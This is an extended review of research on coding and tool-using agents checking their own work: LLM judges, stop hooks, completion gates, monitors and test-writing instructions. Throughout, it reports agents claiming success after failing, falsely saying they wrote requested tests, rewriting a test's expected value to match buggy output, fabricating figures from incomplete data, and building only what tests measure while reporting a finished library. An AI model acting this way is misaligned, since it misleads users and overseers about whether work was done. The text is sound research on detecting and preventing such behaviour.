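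In a small but more direct test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to confidently report success, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. Each of two judges changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so wording can change a verdict.

### Word counts that beat the judges

Advani got better results by training much simpler classifiers, which count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rare ones, and learn which combinations go with false success. Two of them reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks held out of training. If a company could review only 10% of conversations, one of these classifiers would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms, so it is useful for choosing what to review but not for making the final decision.

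On AppWorld, a classifier that saw only the names of the app calls scored 0.95. Runs that ended in false success often contained many calls that read data and few that changed anything. But the classifier's task was easier than on tau2-bench, because the AppWorld set contains no real successes. It only had to separate failures that the agent reported from failures that it didn't.

The classifiers also had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labeled examples of the same kind of work. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.7. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new service, one classifier's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

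The tau2-bench labels are another weak point. Advani defined false success by phrases in the closing message, and the classifiers read that same message, so they may have partly learned to recognize the labeling rule. But in an easier test, hiding the closing message lowered AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924, which suggests that the rest of the conversation also contains useful signs. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, but the sample left out the ambiguous fifth of failures, which a company would also have to deal with.

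False successes were less common in telecom than in the airline and retail tasks. They made up only 15 of the 442 telecom failures. Even if every ambiguous case were also a false success, the share would be about 21%, less than half the rate in the other two services. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and see the state of the service, so a false claim is easier to expose.

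Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only service of its kind in the data. Telecom's tasks, tools and typical wording also differ from those of the other services, and any of these differences could have lowered the rate. Testing whether a second observer makes agents more honest would require running the same tasks with and without one.

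## Does telling an agent to check make it check?

Agents usually write tests when simply told to, but in the largest experiment on this question, the instruction hardly changed how many problems they solved. Instructions may help more when they name a check that can catch errors the agent's usual checks miss, though there is less evidence for this.

### Test writing with one line of advice

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, began with 3,000 recorded runs. Six models had each attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. All of them used Mini-SWE-Agent, whose standing instructions contain one line of advice on testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." The model decides whether, when and how to do so. Chen and colleagues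 searched the trajectories for new Python test files and found very different habits:

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but resolved nearly as many tasks as the best model. The three models that wrote the most tests resolved the fewest tasks. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the tests were useless or harmful. Within a single model, the rate of writing tests differed much less between resolved and unresolved tasks. Claude wrote test files for 84.9% of the tasks it resolved and 79.7% of those it didn't.

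When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they resolved. Harder bugs probably explain both the extra runs and the failures.

The method behind GPT-5.2's 2.4% counts only checks that create a file. It misses checks where the agent runs the project's existing tests or types a few lines of test code directly into the command line, so the 2.4% is not the rate at which GPT-5.2 checked its work.

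### What the test files contained

The test files mostly displayed values for the agent to inspect. Across the five models that wrote enough files to analyze, Chen and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 print statements that showed a value from the running program. An assertion raises an error if a stated condition is false. A print statement only shows the result, so the agent has to notice if it is wrong.

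More than half of the assertions checked for one exact answer. Such an assertion helps only if that answer is right, and in Jensen's test for "55" it was wrong.

### Asking for test files, and forbidding them

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models and ran each one on the same 500 tasks again. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file that would run. For Kimi and DeepSeek, they removed the line about edge cases and told the agents not to write new test files or scripts. This let them compare each of the 2,000 new runs with the same model's original run on the same task.

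| Model | Instruction | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks resolved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 2.4% to 95.6% | 359 to 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 62.0% to 97.8% | 371 to 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% to 30.2% | 317 to 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% to 14.6% | 300 to 291 | −32.9% |

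The instruction changed the agent's behavior as intended on 93.2% of tasks for GPT-5.2, 74.6% for DeepSeek, 68.0% for Kimi and 36.8% for Gemini. Gemini's figure is low because it already wrote test files for most tasks, and with the new instruction it wrote them for nearly all of the rest. The ban was less effective, since Kimi still wrote a test file on almost a third of tasks.

None of the changes in the number of resolved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it resolved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. Agents' results vary from run to run even with the same prompt, and each prompt had only one run per task, so many of these differences may have nothing to do with testing.

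The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. GPT-5.2's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 percentage points worse to 2.8 points better, or 14 tasks in either direction. Kimi's runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better, so it may have solved as many as 32 fewer tasks because of the ban, or no fewer. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that agents work just as well without test files.

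Model calls and token use changed more clearly. Kimi made 35.4% fewer model calls under the ban and read about half as many tokens. GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8% more tokens when it had to produce test files, but resolved no more tasks overall. Gemini's differences in usage were small enough to be due to chance.

Factors other than the instructions may explain some of these differences. The original runs came from a public leaderboard, and some used a different version of the scaffold or a different route to the model. Gemini received its instruction again after every action, while GPT-5.2 received its instruction only at the start.

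The experiment also can't show how Kimi and DeepSeek would do without any checks, because it banned only new test files. Both could still run the existing tests or try out code on the command line. The number of resolved tasks doesn't measure honesty either, because an admitted failure counts the same as a false success.

### Asking for a particular technique

A more expert instruction might produce better tests. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu tried 25 instructions and a default condition with none. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, had to write a Rust program for Zstd, a data-compression format. Most conditions had 160 runs, half at medium reasoning effort and half at very high effort. Luu compared the share of runs in each condition that passed every hidden test.

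No instruction clearly beat the default, which scored well above average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher, but the agents that received it behaved just like those that didn't.

Other instructions changed the agents' behavior without improving the results. One asked for test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before writing the code to make it pass. Agents told to do this wrote about twice as many tests. In 67 of 160 runs, they had a failing test before they wrote much of the program, which never happened in the default runs. They still did worse than the default agents, and when Luu looked at particular features, they were more likely to have tested only easy cases.

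Agents often adopted a technique in name only. Differential testing means giving the same input to independent versions of a program and comparing the outputs. In 135 of 160 runs, agents did something loosely like this, but none built two full versions. Where the technique might have caught a bug, they tended to write the same code twice, with the same mistake in both copies. Agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving that code meets its specification, proved facts about arithmetic instead of checking their code, and one of the proofs only restated its assumptions.

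Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, had a similar problem. Agents mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching the difficult parts. They generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs. They found real bugs in half of those runs, so the technique could work when agents used it properly.

Agents were more compliant when asked to audit the finished code. They did so in 152 of 160 runs, and in 151 they reported a problem and changed something. But they often repeated their original mistake while auditing, and the audits raised costs. Asking for an audit gave the best results of any condition at very high effort but below-average results at medium effort, so the overall score was close to the default.

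A test can cover the right feature and still fail to catch a bug in it. Zstd requires a program to reverse the order of some bits between writing and reading, and agents often forgot to do so. Some of them tested this feature with a palindrome, a sequence that is the same in both directions, so the test passed whether or not the code reversed the bits.

Luu also wrote short instructions aimed at this kind of mistake, telling agents to list likely errors and other plausible readings of the specification, then find a test on which the results would differ, preferably with asymmetric examples. In the Django bug, an agent following them might compare a fixed boundary of 50 with one that moves with the current year, and test a date for which the two give different results.

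These instructions got the highest score in the experiment, but they often didn't work as intended. Agents almost never followed the advice to rederive risky parts in a fresh context, without seeing their existing code. One agent identified the bit order as risky, rederived it and audited its code, but then tested it with a palindrome and failed.

Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. The trials used one model and mainly one task, and Luu published them quickly, without full experimental details. The descriptions of what agents did are more informative than the ranking, because they show agents applying many different techniques in the same superficial way.

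### Naming the check that is missing

An agent given a general request for tests can fail to test the most important feature. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes asking Claude several times to write tests for an app, including in bold type in the project's instructions. Claude wrote many, including 33 for a feature called tour crews and 25 for song battles. None tested submitting a post, the app's core action. Eleven tests checked that pages related to posts appeared on the screen. Others created posts by sending data directly to the server, then tested liking or bookmarking them. All of these tests could have passed even if the button for submitting a post did nothing.

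Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a similar gap and an instruction that helped close it. Engineers asked Claude to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. In some projects, a later session saw that earlier ones had made progress and declared the job done. The engineers had the first session write a list of more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing, and told later sessions to mark a feature as passing only after careful testing.

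Even so, Claude tended to mark features complete too early. It ran checks, such as tests of individual pieces of code or requests sent directly to the server, but these didn't always reveal that a feature failed when someone used it from start to finish. When the engineers explicitly told Claude to operate the site through a browser, as a human user would, it mostly tested features well. It also found and fixed bugs that weren't apparent from the code.

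Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures. The engineers supplied the browser tool as well as the instruction to use it, so their account doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. Claude also couldn't see the browser's built-in alert windows through the tool, and features that relied on those windows tended to have more bugs.

Unlike the instruction in Chen and colleagues' experiment, this one named a check that could show something new. Claude was told to use the browser, where a broken button could stop it just as it would stop a user. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for another test file and let the model decide what to test.

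### Keeping enough budget for the last check

An agent can also accept an instruction to check its work and then run out of chances to do it. In *PhysCodeGym*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents short videos of physical events, such as a rolling object or a glass filling with wine. For each video, the agent had to write a program that recreated the event with simulated physics in Blender, a 3D animation tool. It had three hours and could launch Blender at most 20 times.

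Shao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. Its overall scores were close: 0.479 in Codex and 0.450 in Claude Code, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference was in whether the right events happened in the animation, where it scored 0.550 in Codex and 0.446 in Claude Code.

Two tasks suggest a possible reason. In one, which involved a rolling piece of wood, the agent in Claude Code used up its launches before it could run the final version of its program. The agent in Codex noticed that the wood had stalled, changed the surfaces, used its twentieth launch to run the finished program, and then inspected the result. The event score was 0 in Claude Code and 1 in Codex.

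The wine task went similarly. In Claude Code, the agent's last simulation crashed, and the agent changed several settings but had no launches left to test them. In Codex, it saw that the glass was filling too fast, adjusted the flow twice, and reran the program after each change. Its event score was 0.857, compared with 0 in Claude Code.

Shao and colleagues compared the instructions for these runs. The task text required verification in both products. But Codex's standing instructions also told the agent to "proactively run tests, lint and do whatever you need" to be sure it had finished, and the prompt began with an extra reminder to save the last launch for a final check. The Claude Code instructions that the researchers could recover emphasized honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps.

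This is weak evidence that the wording caused the difference. Shao and colleagues chose two tasks on which Codex had done better, and the original Claude Code prompts no longer existed, so they captured instructions from matching versions of the product. The two scaffolds also differ in more than their prompts. Still, unlike a general request to verify, a reminder to reserve the last launch addresses a specific way that checking fails.

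### Which steps can an instruction change?

Starting a check is the easiest of the five steps to change with an instruction, as GPT-5.2's jump from 2.4% to 95.6% shows. But if the advice is in a separate file, the agent may not open it. In Luu's trials, agents opened one testing guide in only 108 of 160 runs. Choosing a useful check is harder to change, and instructions seem most likely to help when their author already knows what the usual checks miss.

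Instructions can also improve how an agent reads results, but they may need repeated revision. In early runs, the separate evaluator agent that the Anthropic engineer used to find bugs in applications identified real problems, then talked itself into approving the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to address them. After several rounds, the evaluator's grading seemed reasonable, though it still missed bugs in less obvious parts of the applications. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

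The evidence on repair is mostly discouraging. Extra test files produced no measurable gain in resolved tasks, and Luu's audits led to many changes but did not clearly improve the programs. The PhysCodeGym cases suggest that an instruction can at least help an agent keep enough budget to test its final repair.

These experiments provide the least evidence about the reporting step. An Anthropic course recommends a standing instruction that would make false reports easier to spot: "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output." But asking for a check can also give the agent something new to misreport. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu about asking agents for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved correct copy. The agents wrote ordinary unit tests and said they had written snapshot tests.

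## What changes when the scaffold refuses an unchecked claim?

An agent can ignore an instruction to check its work, but it can't end the run if the scaffold requires the check first. In an experiment with agents that design mechanical parts, this kind of completion gate raised the share of completion claims that were correct from 67.6% to 96.0%. However, a gate enforces only the check its builder chose, and some gates have let through code that the agent never tested.

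### How a stop hook works

Users of Claude Code can build a completion gate out of a hook, which is a script of their own that the scaffold runs at a fixed point in a session. Anthropic's documentation lists several such points, including every tool call and the moment when Claude tries to end its turn. A hook at that last point is a stop hook. For the Django date bug, a stop hook with the 2020 test would work like this:

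1. The agent moves the boundary to 50 and writes a closing message without a tool call.
2. Claude Code starts the hook and sends it a description of the event.
3. The hook runs the 2020 test on the files as they now stand.
4. If the test passes, the hook raises no objection and the turn ends.
5. If the test fails, the hook returns the decision "block" with a reason, for instance that "70" still gives 1970. Claude goes back to work, and the hook runs again the next time Claude tries to stop.

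The agent no longer decides whether to run a test, which test to run, or what counts as a pass. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a short guide for developers, recommends this arrangement for checks that a script can perform.

For conditions too vague for a script to check, Anthropic's guide to hooks also describes hooks in which a Claude model judges whether the condition holds. If that model reads only the trajectory, it has the same weaknesses as the judges that accepted confident closing messages as true.

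A strict gate also needs an exit, or an agent that can't fix the bug will loop forever. To prevent this, Claude Code gives the hook a flag that shows whether a stop hook has already sent the agent back. A sample script on claudefa.st, a site about Claude Code, lets the agent stop whenever the flag is set. The script therefore refuses only once, and the agent's second claim gets through even if nothing has changed. An older version of Anthropic's documentation describes another exit, in which the hook halts Claude and displays a reason. A developer could use this to end the run after several refusals and report it as a failure.

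### A gate for mechanical parts

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measured the effect of a gate on 13 tasks. Each task describes a part in words, such as a washer, a stepped shaft, or a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and the agent writes Python code that builds the part as a three-dimensional solid. A program can measure the solid exactly, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The grader applies 122 checks across the tasks, all hidden from the agent.

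Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted every task three times, for 156 attempts per condition. In the first condition, the agent wrote its code in a single reply and got no feedback. In the second, the scaffold ran each version of the code and returned measurements of the solid, including its overall size, its volume, and the radius, position and length of every cylindrical feature. The scaffold didn't report whether the part met the specification, so the agent had to compare them itself.

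Agents claimed completion by writing DONE. The gate applied when DONE arrived with new code, because the agent couldn't yet have seen that code's measurements. The scaffold ran the code, returned the measurements and added "Your DONE was not accepted yet". The agent could then repeat DONE without new code or send a correction. The agent had four turns, plus one more to confirm.

A third condition provided the same measurements but accepted DONE together with new code, so an agent could finish before seeing how its final part turned out. Rodrigues and colleagues had first built their scaffold this way by mistake and found the loophole in an audit halfway through the study. A fourth condition, discussed below, used a separate checker.

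| Condition | False successes | Claims that were correct | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 22 of 156 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements without the gate | 14 of 156 | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Measurements with the gate | 5 of 156 | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Separate checker | 4 of 156 | 95.5% | 61.5% |

Agents that could skip the measurements succeeded exactly as often as agents that never got any. Feedback improved the success rate only when the agent had to look at it before finishing.

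The table counts as false successes only valid solids that failed at least one check. It leaves out code that built nothing, which a user would notice at once. Without feedback, agents claimed completion 153 times. Of those claims, 98 were correct, 22 were for plausible but wrong parts, and 33 were for code that produced no valid solid. With the gate, agents made 126 claims, all for valid solids. Much of the improvement in correct claims therefore came from stopping agents from claiming success on code that didn't work at all.

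### How strong is the evidence for the gate?

The fall from 22 false successes to 5 combines the effects of the measurements and the gate. The fall from 14 to 5 isolates the gate's effect, but the evidence for it is borderline. If the gate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056), just above the conventional 5% threshold. Three models had fewer false successes with the gate, while Qwen went from none to two. There is much stronger evidence that the gate affected the share of claims that were correct (p < 10⁻⁹) and the success rate (p = 0.013).

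Another weakness is that Rodrigues and colleagues ran Sonnet and Qwen without the gate in September 2026, three months after running them with it, and used a different service for Sonnet the second time. A change in the models or the service could explain part of the difference. All the Haiku and DeepSeek runs took place in June, so they don't have this problem. Together, those two models had 10 false successes without the gate and 3 with it.

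One badly worded task also inflates the number of false successes. Its description of an L-shaped bracket allows two readings of the depth, and it accounts for 13 of the 31 false successes in the three main conditions. Without that task, there were 16 false successes with no feedback and 2 with the gate, so the contrast remains. The other errors rarely depended on fine tolerances, and no verdict changed when Rodrigues and colleagues halved every tolerance.

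The gate raised the average input per attempt from 211 tokens to 2,821, about thirteen times as much, and the average output from 735 tokens to 1,549, about twice as much. Both amounts are small by the standards of long coding sessions.

Seeing the measurements also made some agents' stated confidence better at separating successes from failures. Haiku's AUROC rose from 0.72 without feedback to 0.98 with the gate, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.65 to 0.83. Qwen reported complete confidence whatever the result, so its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

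### The bushing with half a hole

One of the five false successes that passed the gate was a flanged bushing, a sleeve with a rim at one end. DeepSeek had to give it a hole 20 mm wide and 30 mm long, but made the hole only 15 mm long. The measurements correctly showed the shorter length. In its final reply, the agent noted that the hole was half as long as required, then wrote DONE with a confidence of 0.60.

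The gate worked as designed, ensuring that the agent had measurements of its final version. The agent read them correctly but neither repaired the part nor admitted that the part was wrong. A gate that compared the hole's length with the specification would have refused the claim, but someone would first have to turn each requirement into a program. The gate in this study accepted any claim that followed a measurement, so it needed no such work and is easy to add to other design tools. However, the agent still has to judge whether the part meets the specification.

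### Putting another agent in charge of the gate

If nobody has written a program to judge an agent's work, a second agent can judge it. In the fourth condition of the mechanical-design study, one model played three roles. A planner wrote the steps, a coder wrote the code, and a checker compared the measurements with the specification and decided whether the part was finished.

The checker let through only 4 false successes, but it accepted only 89 parts, compared with 126 for the simpler gate, and rejected 11 correct ones. In 53 of the 60 failed attempts, the coder never produced a valid solid, so those attempts never reached the point where a checker could help. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's advice instead of the raw results of running its code.

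In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) divided the work between a coder and a tester while keeping those results available to the coder. Their 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, which predicts how objects bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The coder could run its own code up to three times before handing each version to the tester. The tester received a compiled copy that it could run but not read, so it had to write its tests from the specification. The scaffold kept those tests and ran them on every new version. Only the tester could submit the work, and only when all its tests passed.

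In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. Its first version matched a known solution with an error of only about 10⁻¹¹. The tester, GPT-6 Astra, tried other loads and other ways of dividing the object, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, 4 still failed. The tester then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount, which should have moved every point inside with it, but one point didn't. The coder traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the hidden grader.

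When Astra instead wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct. Hamdi and colleagues estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed. When each model wrote its code in a single reply, the estimates were 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. These comparisons overstate what the tester contributed, because the single-reply versions couldn't run any code. The study didn't test either model working alone and able to run and revise its code.

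### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

A tester also needs to know what the finished work should do, and a user's request may be too short to settle that. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer's account of the scaffold with a separate evaluator, describes how to settle it in advance. A planner first expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. Before each stage, the agent building the application proposes what it will make and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For a program for making simple video games, the stage covering the level editor had 27 criteria.

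The evaluator then uses the running application through a browser, as a person would, and tests the server and the database. It grades features, function, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the builder gets a detailed list of problems.

The engineer asked both Claude Opus 4.5 working alone and the full scaffold to build a game maker. The solo version looked right at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's version produced a playable game with some minor flaws, and it cost over 20 times as much.

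This comparison covers one run of each. The planner had also turned the request into 16 features, well beyond what the solo agent attempted, so neither the improvement nor the cost is due to the evaluator alone. Unlike a script that runs a test, a model in charge of a gate can also reason its way into approving work it was going to refuse, as this evaluator did in early runs.

When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the separate stages and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. The evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the stronger model handled reliably, but it still caught gaps in harder work. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In a second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording from the microphone.

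### Catching bad data during the run

A gate at the end may come too late if the agent has already built its work on bad data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this by breaking the tools of four agents that worked with files, databases and a small web server. Some faults produced an obvious error, such as a refusal to open a file. Others returned data that looked normal but was incomplete.

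In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time and gave no answer or admitted failure 37.1% of the time. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. In one case, a faulty tool returned half the rows, and the agent added them up without noticing the rest were missing. It reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right figure was $48,750.

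Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reads each later step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, a program checks whether at least one of the answer's main figures appears in a tool's output. For sums, averages and counts, the program also recalculates the result from the data the agent retrieved. The model checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent may revise it once.

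With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version relied on the model to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues therefore moved most of the final check into ordinary code.

Simply telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%, a drop more than half as large as the monitor's. But the instruction didn't help agents recover from the fault, and the share of correct answers stayed about the same, at 44.9%.

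Neither remedy did much to prevent fabrication when data was incomplete. The rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1% with the monitor, and was about 40% with the instruction. The monitor starts supervising the agent's steps after an error appears, and a shortened table doesn't produce one. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final check would also accept the $32,000, because that is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch the mistake, the check would need independent evidence of how many rows there should be.

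### Checking before trying again

Tools can also report an error after an action has worked. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, the bank may have received it, so a second attempt could pay twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) have the scaffold check the outside system for the intended effect after an unclear result, and try again only if the effect is missing. The scaffold also attaches an idempotency key to the request, a label that lets the server recognize a repeat and ignore it.

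A test of the verify-before-retry rule used a simulator and a small Gemini model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, agents without the rule repeated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for agents with it.

Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The comparison also favors the rule, because the prompt for the other agents told them to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Agents without those instructions might have been more careful.

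A separate comparison on the same task, at a medium fault level, shows which part of the rule mattered:

| What happens after an unclear result | Task succeeded | Repeated an action |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, never retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | About 72% | About 28% |

Checking seems to account for the improvement, and retrying afterward didn't clearly help. The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that retrying did harm, although each retry creates another chance for an error.

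The check also has to cover the whole effect of the action. In Mansoor and colleagues' second task, the agent records an invoice. A check that only looks for a new row in the database would accept an invoice with the wrong amount, so their check also compares the invoice number and the amount.

### Early checks and final audits

If a check can run at any point, its timing is a design choice. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) leave that choice to a search program called Vestrum, which uses language models to read failed trajectories, propose changes to an existing scaffold, and try them on a few practice tasks. It keeps a set of changes only if the results improve enough.

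All the checks that Vestrum kept acted before the run ended. For example, in a system that answers questions about an agent's past actions, the scaffold compares each note with its source as it writes the note to memory. During practice, this check found and repaired problems in 17 of the 18 notes it examined.

Vestrum didn't keep the auditors that reviewed every finished answer. One of them rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and spoiling 9. Another changed 22 answers about long conversations, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement of uncertainty. These auditors had the source material, yet they did the same kind of damage as the models that Huang and colleagues asked to reconsider their answers without source material.

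To test the value of the early checks, Parashar and colleagues switched off only those checks on new tasks. The score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100 on a task in which agents discover hidden rules, and from 75.1% to 73.2% on the questions about conversations. Each drop was about half of Vestrum's total gain over the original scaffold.

The evidence is weaker for coding. Vestrum added a gate that refuses the agent's first change to an existing file until the agent has written down what must stay true and prepared a script to test it. With this and three other changes, the scaffold passed 70.3% of the hidden checks on eight difficult command-line tasks, up from 63.7%, at almost the same cost. But the gate may have contributed nothing to the gain. In practice runs, one of the other changes had already led the agent to do what the gate required, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

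### A gate that tested a different version

Even a simple gate can let unchecked code through. Besides the coder-tester pair, Hamdi and colleagues built a scaffold for a single agent. It accepted a submission only if the agent had run some Python code and the latest run had ended without an error. But the agent submitted its final code in a separate step, and the scaffold didn't check that this was the code the agent had just run.

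Agents submitted 146 wrong programs through this gate, and they had changed 14 of those after the last test. OpenHands, a more general scaffold without the gate, had only one such case among 103 wrong submissions. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its own tests on a program for metal that deforms permanently, then rewrote the formula that tracks the deformation and submitted the new version untested. The grader found negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. The stop hook described above avoids this problem because it runs the test itself, on the files the agent is about to leave behind.

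Requiring a run without errors is also a weak condition, since a program that prints one word would satisfy it. Language models reviewed the 249 wrong submissions from both scaffolds and judged that 73.1% had tests that covered too few cases. In 30 submissions, the agent had adjusted the test or its reading of the result instead of fixing the code. For instance, Kimi K3 had a test with the correct expected value for the stress in a piece of metal. When its program gave a different value, Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program.

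### When the agent writes and grades its own test

That example shows the risk of a gate that accepts any test the agent wrote. Parashar and colleagues tried agent-written checks during Vestrum's development, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to write and grade one for each requirement of a coding task. Results improved on two tasks, but on others the agent failed hidden checks it had previously passed, and the cost rose to 1.9 times the original. According to the development notes, the agent wrote checks that mirrored its fix, used the code's own formula as the expected answer, or dismissed a failure as a fault in the test.

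Other gates and reviewers did little better. A separate model that reviewed the finished work found real bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result of any hidden check. A hook that could send the agent back only once per session had no measurable effect either, because it worked more like advice than a gate. The sample stop hook also refuses only once, so it may have the same problem. All these trials used a handful of practice tasks, so they are better evidence of how such checks fail than of how often they fail.

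Some gates had the opposite problem and almost never let an answer through. In the task about hidden rules, an early gate accepted a rule only if it agreed with the agent's recorded observations. On its own, this gate let the agent finish in only 2 of 6 runs, because the agent couldn't write rules that passed. Another gate, which required more varied evidence, held back the answer in every run and lowered the average score by 10 points.

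### Building only what the gate tests

A gate with good tests, run on the right version, can still accept work that the user didn't ask for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to take a data table built in React, a web framework, and rebuild it in Angular, another framework, as a library, which is a set of components that other programs can use. Testing a library in a browser requires a small demonstration page that uses it, so the 222 tests ran on the page, not directly on the library.

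The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In six runs, they couldn't use the tests and produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another twelve runs, they could run the tests as they worked but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

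Ma and colleagues then looked at four functions of the table: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs, at least one of these functions was missing from the library or present but unused, because the agent had written the working version directly into the demonstration page. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library, but the agent reported that it had delivered the standalone components.

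To confirm that the library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with functions that do nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

A warning in the prompt didn't reliably prevent missing or unused functions. In six of the twelve runs, the prompt told the agents to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. None of Claude's three runs with the warning had a missing or unused function, compared with two of its three runs without it. With GPT-5.5, the problem appeared in both of the warned runs in which the agent used the tests.

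The agents in this study ran the tests without a gate forcing them to. A gate that required all 222 tests to pass would still have accepted four of the seven defective deliveries, and the other three were each one test short. A better gate could include Ma and colleagues' check, which disables the library and passes only if the tests then fail. This check applies Willison's rule that a test should fail when someone undoes the change, and it would have exposed unused code in five of the seven runs. In the other two, the affected functions were missing from the library, so the gate would also have to check that they exist.

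## Can an agent learn checking from demonstrations?

An agent can learn to fix more of its mistakes by imitating a stronger model, but the results depend on whose mistakes the stronger model corrects. Luo and colleagues trained agents on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing the agents' own work, and the share of tasks the agents solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. There is much less evidence that demonstrations make agents start checks they would otherwise skip.

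### The teacher's mistakes and the student's

Distillation means training a weaker model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In whole-trajectory distillation, the teacher does each task from start to finish, and the student learns to predict every action the teacher took.

The student then sees checks in situations it will rarely face. With the Django date bug, a strong teacher may compare the two digits with the current year on its first try, run a test and see it pass. A student that copies this run learns that tests pass after an edit. It doesn't learn what to do after changing 70 to 50, the mistake it is more likely to make. In Luo and colleagues' training experiment, the first candidate was correct 44.79% of the time for the teacher, GLM-5.2, and 12.02% of the time for the smallest student, Qwen3.5-9B.

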